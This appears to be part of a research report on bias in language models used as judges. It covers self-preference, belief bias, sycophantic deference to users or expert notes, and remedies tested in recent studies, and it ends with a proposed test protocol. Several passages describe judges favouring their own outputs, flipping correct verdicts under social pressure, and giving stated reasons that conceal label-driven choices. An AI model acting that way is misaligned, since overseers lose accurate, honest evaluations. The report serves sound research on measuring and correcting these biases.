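The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), asks whether people may reasonably examine evidence against their views more closely than evidence for them. In his example, Socrates tries to convince Cebes, who doesn't believe in immortal souls, that human beings have them. Cebes might reply that the argument must contain a flaw because its conclusion is false. Or his suspicion of a flaw might lead him to read the argument more carefully than usual and find an ambiguity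 he would otherwise have missed.

In both cases, Cebes remains unconvinced only because of what he already believed. Kelly nevertheless considers the first response generally illegitimate, because Cebes uses his belief as his reason for rejecting the argument. In the second, however, his reason is the ambiguity, which would be just as good a reason if a believer in immortal souls had found it.

Lord, Ross and Lepper partly defended the students in their death penalty experiment. They thought it reasonable to trust studies more when they agree with a known or strongly assumed truth, and faulted the students only if their initial beliefs were stronger than their evidence warranted. Kelly objects that if people discount whatever conflicts with their current view, their final view will depend on the order in which they happened to get the evidence.

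The source example shows where the discounting goes wrong. Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 0.5. One source says it is true, then another, equally trustworthy and independent of the first, says it is false. The reader should go up to 0.75 and back to 0.5, or down to 0.25 and back if the answers come in the other order. After hearing yes and then no, the reader should also lower the probability that the second source is trustworthy to one third. The mistake is to then use that one third to recalculate how much weight to give the second source's answer, which makes the final probability 0.6, or 0.4 if the order is reversed.

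The recalculation counts the reader's doubts twice, once to lower trust in the source and again to lower the value of what it said. A consistent reader would also reduce trust in the first source to one third, since the two sources contradict each other. Kelly's objection therefore shows that it is a mistake to give opposing evidence less weight, but a reader can still rate the source of a surprising claim lower.

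Kelly is more tolerant of unequal scrutiny. He thinks that how long to spend on an argument is a practical question, and the answer might depend on whether one has a flight to catch. Scientists spend more effort on results that their theories can't explain than on results that fit, and he doesn't think this is unreasonable. How confident to be is a separate question, and depends partly on which alternative explanations a person has thought of. If an opponent of uniforms realises that Hillside's new head teacher could explain the fall in bullying, and a supporter doesn't, the two may reasonably differ in how confident they are.

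Despite this excuse, people who know that they look harder for faults on the other side should be less confident of the views that have benefited. Kelly imagines a similar case, in which one learns about a man called Leopold from someone who passes on only the bad news. A low opinion of Leopold is reasonable until one finds out about the filtering, and then one should adjust it.

The faults a judge finds by reading an opposing argument more closely are real, so that argument may deserve its low mark. In that case the agreeable argument's mark is too high, and the remedy is to lower it. Lack of time is also a weak reason for not checking a short essay again, because doing so takes little time. A user comparing the two marks usually doesn't know that one essay was read more closely. Developers are better placed to correct the difference, at least once they have measured it.

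### Where the defence fails

Background knowledge doesn't help with a question that the text alone can settle, such as whether an argument is valid. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid even though penguins can't fly.

There is an exception when the judge can't check every step. Kelly gives the example of the ancient philosopher Zeno, who argued that motion was impossible. People who could see things moving were entitled to conclude that his arguments were flawed, even if they couldn't find the flaw. A judge might likewise suspect a mistake in a forty-page proof of something absurd. The exception doesn't cover the argument about penguins, because a judge can check all three of its sentences.

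A judge may also know something relevant that its instructions tell it to leave out. *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others* (Anderson, Leventhal and colleagues, 2019) discusses this in people who assess whether someone else's judgement was reasonable. They should set aside information that the other person didn't have, and they show belief bias if they don't. If a student argues well from the lottery of schools, a later study that contradicts the lottery doesn't make the student's reasoning worse. The judges that ignored a wrong reference answer may well have been right about goalkeepers, but they made a related mistake, since their task was to check for a match. A sensible judge would mark the match as instructed and report separately that the reference looked wrong.

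Rating a bare assertion higher because one agrees with it is harder to defend than it first appears. An unsupported assertion is some evidence for its claim if the reader has any reason to trust the writer. But in the source example, an assertion triples the odds of a claim however likely the claim was beforehand, so asserting "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" supports that claim no more than asserting the opposite supports the opposite. The first claim is still far more believable after both assertions are read, but only because it was already that much more believable before.

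The best defense of scoring these sentences 6 and 1 is that the prompt was about persuasiveness. If "persuasive" means "likely to be believed by a reader", the true sentence should score higher. The human raters evidently didn't understand the word that way, since they gave both sentences a 1. Scores based on that definition could be reasonable as predictions of belief, but they would be useless to anyone who wanted to know how much an argument added.

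Double counting can also happen between a judge and its user. Suppose both initially give a claim a probability of 0.1, and the judge reports a probability of 0.17 that the claim's source is reliable. If the user mistakes this for an independent finding about the source and applies it to what the source said, the user ends up at 0.13 instead of 0.25. For a claim that both initially give a probability of 0.9, the same mistake leads to 0.98 instead of 0.96. The source's word should triple the odds in both cases, but with double counting it multiplies them by only 1.4 for the unlikely claim and by 4.6 for the likely one.

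To avoid this, a judge would have to rate the source's reliability separately from how well the argument supports its conclusion, which a single quality score doesn't allow.

### Authors, users and the judge's own opinion

A good record can justify some trust in one's own work. Take the invented judge with a sensitivity (d') of 1.68, which passes 80% of sound texts and 20% of flawed ones by other authors. If s is the share of an author's texts that are sound, the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes is

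c = ln[(1 − s) / s] / d'.

When half the texts are sound, the best cut-off, c, is 0. If three quarters of the judge's own texts are sound, the best cut-off is −0.65, close to the −0.61 of the judge that applied a lower threshold to its own work. It would then pass 93% of its own sound texts and 43% of its flawed ones, and its accuracy on its own texts would rise from 80% to 84%.

A judge can therefore make the fewest mistakes overall by setting a lower threshold for its own text. But this more than doubles the share of its own flawed texts that the judge accepts, so it is a bad policy for finding errors. It is also unfair for comparing models, because each text would get extra credit for its author's past success.

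The judge would also need a trustworthy figure for s, from a test or an independent assessor, because estimating its reliability from its own favourable verdicts would be circular. An author's record of good work is useful only where the judge is unsure. If the judge has already noticed that the Hillside argument has no comparison group, the author's previous essays don't fix that flaw.

A user's agreement can be weak evidence that a conclusion is true. How weak depends on who the user is and how likely they were to agree anyway. An immunologist's opinion of a claim about vaccines is some evidence about whether the claim is true. But people usually agree with the essays they write, good or bad, so a judge learns almost nothing when an essay's author says "I agree with this."

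Even reliable testimony may not justify changing a verdict. If a judge is 80% confident in one of two answers, a user's preference for the other should change its verdict only if such users are right more than 80% of the time. The models Kim and Khashabi tested usually adopted a rival answer that a user asserted without an argument, although they had no information about the user's expertise. When the user also gives an argument, expertise may make a doubtful premise more credible, but it can't help if the premises wouldn't adequately support the conclusion even if they were true.

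A judge's opinion can most reasonably influence a rating when it rests on evidence about the premises. If several large studies had found no effect of uniforms on bullying, a judge would have grounds to doubt that bullying reports at Hillside fell by a third. That doubt would be a reason to lower the mark for acceptability, but not for sufficiency, which is judged assuming the figure is true.

The evidence must also warrant the opinion, as Lord, Ross and Lepper's defence requires. The claims about White and Black people owning property clearly fail this test. An association between certain phrases and racist writing may help a model detect racism, but it isn't evidence that a particular group shouldn't own property. Many debate topics also depend on values, such as how much weight a school should give to comfort, and a model's habit of taking one side on them doesn't show that the other side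 is wrong.

### The invented man as a reply

Zahraei and colleagues' experiment with the invented Dr Soriel Anvik seems to directly counter this defence, because the scores followed an opinion the model had picked up in training rather than any truth about him.

The Bayesian defence, however, only requires beliefs to be reasonable given the evidence, even if they are false. In this case, the evidence was the training documents. Psychologists have given people opposing beliefs in a similar way. In *The Theory-Ladenness of Data*, one group received evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded and another that they were warm-blooded, and each came to believe strongly in its theory. At least one group had to be wrong, but that alone doesn't make either group's reasoning irrational.

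A better criticism of the model's belief is that its training repeated the same material many times. Rereading a brochure gives a person no new evidence, so repetition could leave a model with a stronger opinion than the documents justify. The experiment wasn't designed to measure this, and the scores can't show how confident the model should have been.

The clearer error is that the model answered the wrong question. Even a reasonable belief that Anvik is intelligent doesn't make a bare statement that he is smart more rhetorically effective. The drop in scores for strong arguments against him is less clearly an error, because a model that had learned to admire Anvik might reasonably doubt their premises.

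Researchers could determine how much of the drop this explains by asking the model separate questions after the training: how likely Anvik is to be smart, how likely each premise is to be true, and how well the premises would support the conclusion if they were all true. The documents could justify a change in the first two answers but contain nothing relevant to the third, so if the third also moved in Anvik's favour, the Bayesian defence would not apply to that change.

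## What makes a judge's standards more even?

A good remedy makes a judge pass fewer of the flawed texts on the side it favours, without making it fail more of the sound ones. The invented judge that scrutinises its own work less passes 80% of sound texts, whoever wrote them, but it passes 40% of its own flawed texts and only 20% of other authors'. Suppose a developer subtracts points from the judge's marks for its own texts until it passes only 20% of the flawed ones. The judge is no better at telling sound texts from flawed ones, so it will then pass only 60% of its own sound texts. The false acceptance rates now match, but the judge fails more of its own sound texts than of other authors'.

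The test needs one exception, because a judge with a lower threshold for the side it favours also accepts some sound texts that it would have rejected on the other side. After a fair correction, the judge no longer accepts those texts, so its true acceptance rate on the favoured side should fall, but not below the rate on the other side.

### Disguising the author

If a judge favours texts that it recognises as its own, making them harder to recognise should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on questions about long stories and articles. Five models each chose one of four answers and explained the choice. The models then judged pairs of these responses in which one answer was right and the other wrong. The larger models overrated their own responses. DeepSeek-V3, for example, preferred its own response in 73% of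 decisions, but its answer was right in only 66%.

Another model then replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. The judges recognised their own responses less often, and when their own answer was wrong, they chose the correct rival answer more often. To check whether the synonyms had made the explanations worse, Mahbub and Feng showed the same altered pairs to judges that had written neither response. The change affected those judges significantly less. People who compared 500 originals with their altered versions also rated them equal in quality.

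This is good evidence that wording contributes to the bias. However, the improvement covers only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, so we can't tell whether the judge also abandoned more of its correct answers. The small judges may also have had little favouritism to remove. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applies its control for question difficulty to the same five models and reports a surplus of about 6 to 8 points for Llama 4 Scout, but negative surpluses for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

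Mahbub and Feng then disguised the rival's response more thoroughly by having the judge paraphrase it, so that both were in the judge's style. Self-recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. With no difference in style left, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with.

A further test swapped the explanations, so the rival's correct answer came with the judge's explanation. The three larger models became more inclined to choose that answer, which suggests that style can sometimes outweigh a judge's own opinion. With essays, replacing words with synonyms can hide who wrote an argument for school uniforms, but any paraphrase that preserves the argument still shows which side it takes.

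### Changing the judge's internal activity

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove self-preference by changing the model's internal activity. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and the majority verdict of three other models served as the reference. The researchers recorded the judge's internal activity during biased and unbiased decisions and calculated the average difference. Adding this difference, a *steering vector*, to the activity during a new decision should push the judge towards an unbiased verdict. They also optimised a vector to make the biased vote less likely and the correct one more likely.

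The table shows how many votes each intervention reversed when the prompt didn't reveal the authors. The top row is a hypothetical judge that always votes against itself.

| Intervention | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the rival | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Average-difference vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
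| Further training on preferences | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A good remedy would have a high figure in the first column and low figures in the other two. The average-difference vector makes the judge almost always choose its rival. The optimised vector leaves more of the judge's deserved votes for itself unchanged, but it also makes the judge switch to its own summary in half the cases where it had rightly rejected that summary as worse.

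Barzdukas and colleagues emphasise the 97%, far above the 49% from further training. The advantage shrinks once the judge's other votes are counted too. Suppose the judge's own summary was worse in 200 cases and the judge voted for it in 100 of them, a false acceptance rate of 50%. The optimised vector would lower this rate to about 27%, and further training would lower it to about 30%. But the judge would keep only 53% of its deserved votes for itself with the vector, compared with 89% with the training. By the test set out above, the training did better. All these results come from one small judge, one rival and one kind of text.

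### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer can also leave the judge alone and adjust its scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, did this with ten models that answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers. Their starting point is the Elo system from chess, which updates a model's rating after each comparison:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

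The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is normally fixed, here at 32. A model with an even chance of winning gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points if it wins. UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment) adds a small neural network that compares both answers with the judge's own answer to the prompt. The network can shrink K or count the vote as less than a full win. If it counts a suspicious win as 0.7, the gain falls to 32 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 6.4 points.

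Zhang and colleagues trained the network without human labels, by rewarding it for bringing each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten. On 100 new prompts, the spread between judges fell by 63.4%, and the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. Before the correction, the judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above what the other judges gave them. Afterwards the range was 15% below to 4% above.

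Judges can agree more closely while becoming less accurate. When the researchers withheld the judge's own answer from the network, the judges agreed even more closely, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than with no correction. Averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, higher than UDA's. UDA may therefore be most useful to someone who can run only one judge, though training the network required all ten.

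Zhang and colleagues concede that their method, UDA, could reinforce a bias that most of the judges share. This matters when judging opinions, since the models Zahraei's team tested all leaned the same way. UDA corrects the ratings of models rather than the marks of individual essays, so it has no acceptance rates to compare.

### Panels and debates

A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how much errors overlap when the same model votes several times. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges, where 1 means that every vote errs on the same cases. Their formula predicted the accuracy of real panels to within two percentage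 points. With a correlation of 0.7, it predicts that the five-judge panel would be right 81% of the time, barely better than a single judge.

Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent. This is consistent with the shared errors in the five-family panel of Pombal and colleagues.

Independence doesn't always help either. If each judge passes 75% of flawed texts, as was typical in the Singapore study of feedback on programs, a majority of five independent judges would pass 90% of them.

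Debate between models can make a judge's standards less even. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model give a verdict and another criticise it, then let the first revise it. They measured how often the final verdict stayed the same when they reversed the order of the answers, padded one of them, or claimed that most people preferred one. In one pairing, the share of verdicts unchanged by reversing the order fell from 77.2% to 59.4% after the first round, and the share unchanged by a claim about majority opinion fell from 72.8% to 64.2%. Further rounds recovered little of the loss.

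Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but some of that effect may be noise. The critic's prompt encouraged it to disagree, and a meandering debate could end differently on a second run with the same prompt. Their other arrangement, in which a *meta-judge* reads several independent verdicts, did better, especially when the meta-judge wrote its own verdict instead of selecting one. They did not test self-preference.

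Yang and colleagues report large gains from debate, up to 32 percentage points when a very weak judge debated a strong one. But their software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened, so they don't claim that the debate caused the improvement.

### Does reasoning make a judge fairer?

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. They added irrelevant cues to a comparison and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, turning reasoning on raised average consistency across six biases from about 85% to 91%, and consistency when one answer had extra padding from 73.9% to 83.5%.

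Self-preference was not one of the six, but one cue named the author of an answer as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert. Reasoning helped least with this cue, raising consistency from 91.2% to 93.2% overall but lowering it from 85.7% to 83.7% on the hardest conversations. Earlier studies found similarly mixed effects of reasoning on self-preference.

Combining methods can also help. Sadman Kabir Soumik (2026) had judges apply a rubric, reason step by step and see each pair in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4 then agreed with human preferences 11.5 percentage points more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.5 points more often. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little. Agreement with people is a useful measure of quality, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from judgments of the side the judge favoured.

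Other experiments suggest that a judge's written reasons may have little to do with what influenced its choice. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of answers labeled with invented dates and authors. GPT-4o chose the first of two explanations 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but 42% of the time when the researchers swapped the labels. Gemini chose the first of two short stories 83% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the second to a language model, but 61% of the time after a swap.

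Both judges had to give a brief reason for each choice. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned a label. Each comparison used only 100 pairs, so the smallest shifts, of three or four points, could be chance, but a shift of 30 points is too large to dismiss.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether labels also change a judge's reasons when its verdict stays the same. Five small models compared paraphrases of one summary, with labels that attributed each version to a language model or to older software. The researchers report that the judges largely rewrote their explanations even when they didn't change their verdicts. The size of this effect is doubtful, because the reported distances between explanations, 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, seem too high. By the paper's own formula, two texts with no similarity would score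 0.5, and two comments on the same summaries should score lower. The paper's measure of whether an explanation echoes its label is easier to believe, at about 0.43 for Mistral-7B and at most 0.10 for three of the other models.

Tapwal and colleagues also compared two ways of making a judge reason. One told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. Padding a summary or making it sound more confident swayed these judges more than it swayed judges without such instructions, possibly because each criterion gives a judge another chance to reward a superficial quality.

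The other method, Proof-Before-Preference, has the judge write notes with quotations on each criterion, then locks the notes and allows scores based only on them. In one test, judges compared equally good paraphrases under false labels, gave a verdict and then learned the true labels. Ordinary judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, and judges with locked notes in 5% to 22%. But judges with locked notes called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie, and a judge that always called a tie would never have changed its verdict. The test therefore doesn't show whether judges with locked notes can still recognise a better text.

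### What a judge's reasons can show

If a judge points out the missing comparison group at Hillside, it has noticed the problem, but a judge that doesn't mention it may still have noticed it. A judge's explanation for giving the essay a 4 is even weaker evidence, because GPT-4o's reasons would have looked equally sensible whichever way the labels had biased it.

To find out what standard a judge applies, one therefore has to change the text or its presentation and see whether the mark changes.

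### Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge with tools can check facts instead of relying on the text. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied four such judges, which could run code, query databases and inspect files to assess whether an AI agent had completed a task such as moving a database. Each judged every case three times without a hint, then three times with a note that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

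The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived but still failed the agent. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

Three models compared the judges' work with and without the note. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the four judges. They found that in 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong reversals and 75% of Claude Opus's, the judge had investigated as before, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Uneven scrutiny or a lack of evidence does not explain these reversals. The Claude judges also reversed more often when they investigated longer, though difficult cases may both take longer and be easier to overturn. The two open-weight judges reversed less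 often when they investigated longer.

Brown's team then told Sonnet in its prompt that earlier verdicts might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. Wrong reversals fell from 18% to 5%, but useful corrections, where the original verdict was wrong and the note was right, also fell from 30% to 12%. Treating each reversal as a "yes", sensitivity rose from 0.39 to 0.47 and the criterion from 0.72 to 1.41. The instruction mostly made Sonnet harder to persuade, and improved its ability to tell good corrections from bad ones only slightly, if at all.

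The instruction is still worthwhile if the judge is usually right. If 80% of Sonnet's original verdicts were correct, the notes would lower its accuracy by 8.4 points without the instruction and by 1.6 points with it. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note to expect, so it might work less well against an unfamiliar one.

### A proposed test protocol

The proposed protocol below combines controls from the studies in this report. Nobody appears to have run the full protocol on arguments.

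For each topic, the researcher writes four short arguments. On school uniforms, two use the Hillside evidence, one arguing for uniforms and one against, and both contain the same flaw. The other two use the lottery of schools. All four should have the same length and format, because most of the judges Soumik tested strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. Human readers should confirm that the flaw is equally easy to see on both sides. The researcher then varies the presentation:

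| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | For uniforms; against uniforms |
| Evidence | Hillside (flawed); lottery (sound) |
| Author label | The judge, writing for an assigned side; another model, writing for an assigned side; no label |
| User's stated view | Favours uniforms; opposes uniforms; no view |

This makes 36 presentations per topic, each in a new conversation. The words "for an assigned side" stop the author label from implying an opinion. The main test of how the user's view affects the judge should compare the two opposite remarks, since a prompt with no remark may not be neutral. In separate conversations, the researcher also asks the judge which side it takes and how likely each conclusion is to be true.

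In each presentation, the judge gives a mark from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supports the conclusion if the premises are true, decides whether the argument passes, and then lists its faults with quotations. The mark comes first because listing faults beforehand could change it. A second set of runs can reverse this order to test whether listing faults first makes the judge's standards more even. In a third set, the judge still sees the user's remark but fills in a form for an examiner, to reveal whether it softens its reports for the user.

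The researcher records the true and false acceptance rates for each side, and how often the judge names the missing comparison group. The likely readings are:

| On the favoured side | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both acceptance rates rise, and the judge names the gap as often as before | Lower threshold |
| Only the false acceptance rate rises, and the judge names the gap less often | Uneven scrutiny |
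| Marks follow the conclusion, and replacing Hillside with the lottery changes little | Changed criterion |
| The difference disappears on the examiner's form | Softened report |
| Both sides have the same high false acceptance rate | General leniency |

With 100 topics, a rise in false acceptance from 20% to 40% would be about three standard errors, enough to detect a bias. The corresponding fall in sensitivity would be only about two standard errors, so identifying the cause of the bias takes more topics than detecting it.

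To test a remedy, the researcher runs the whole set again with it in place. If it works, the judge should accept flawed arguments on the favoured side less often, at a rate closer to the other side's, and should still accept sound arguments there at least as often as on the other side. Labelling an argument as the judge's own doesn't give it the judge's style, so a test of self-preference also needs arguments the judge actually wrote, both in their original wording and with a few synonyms swapped in.
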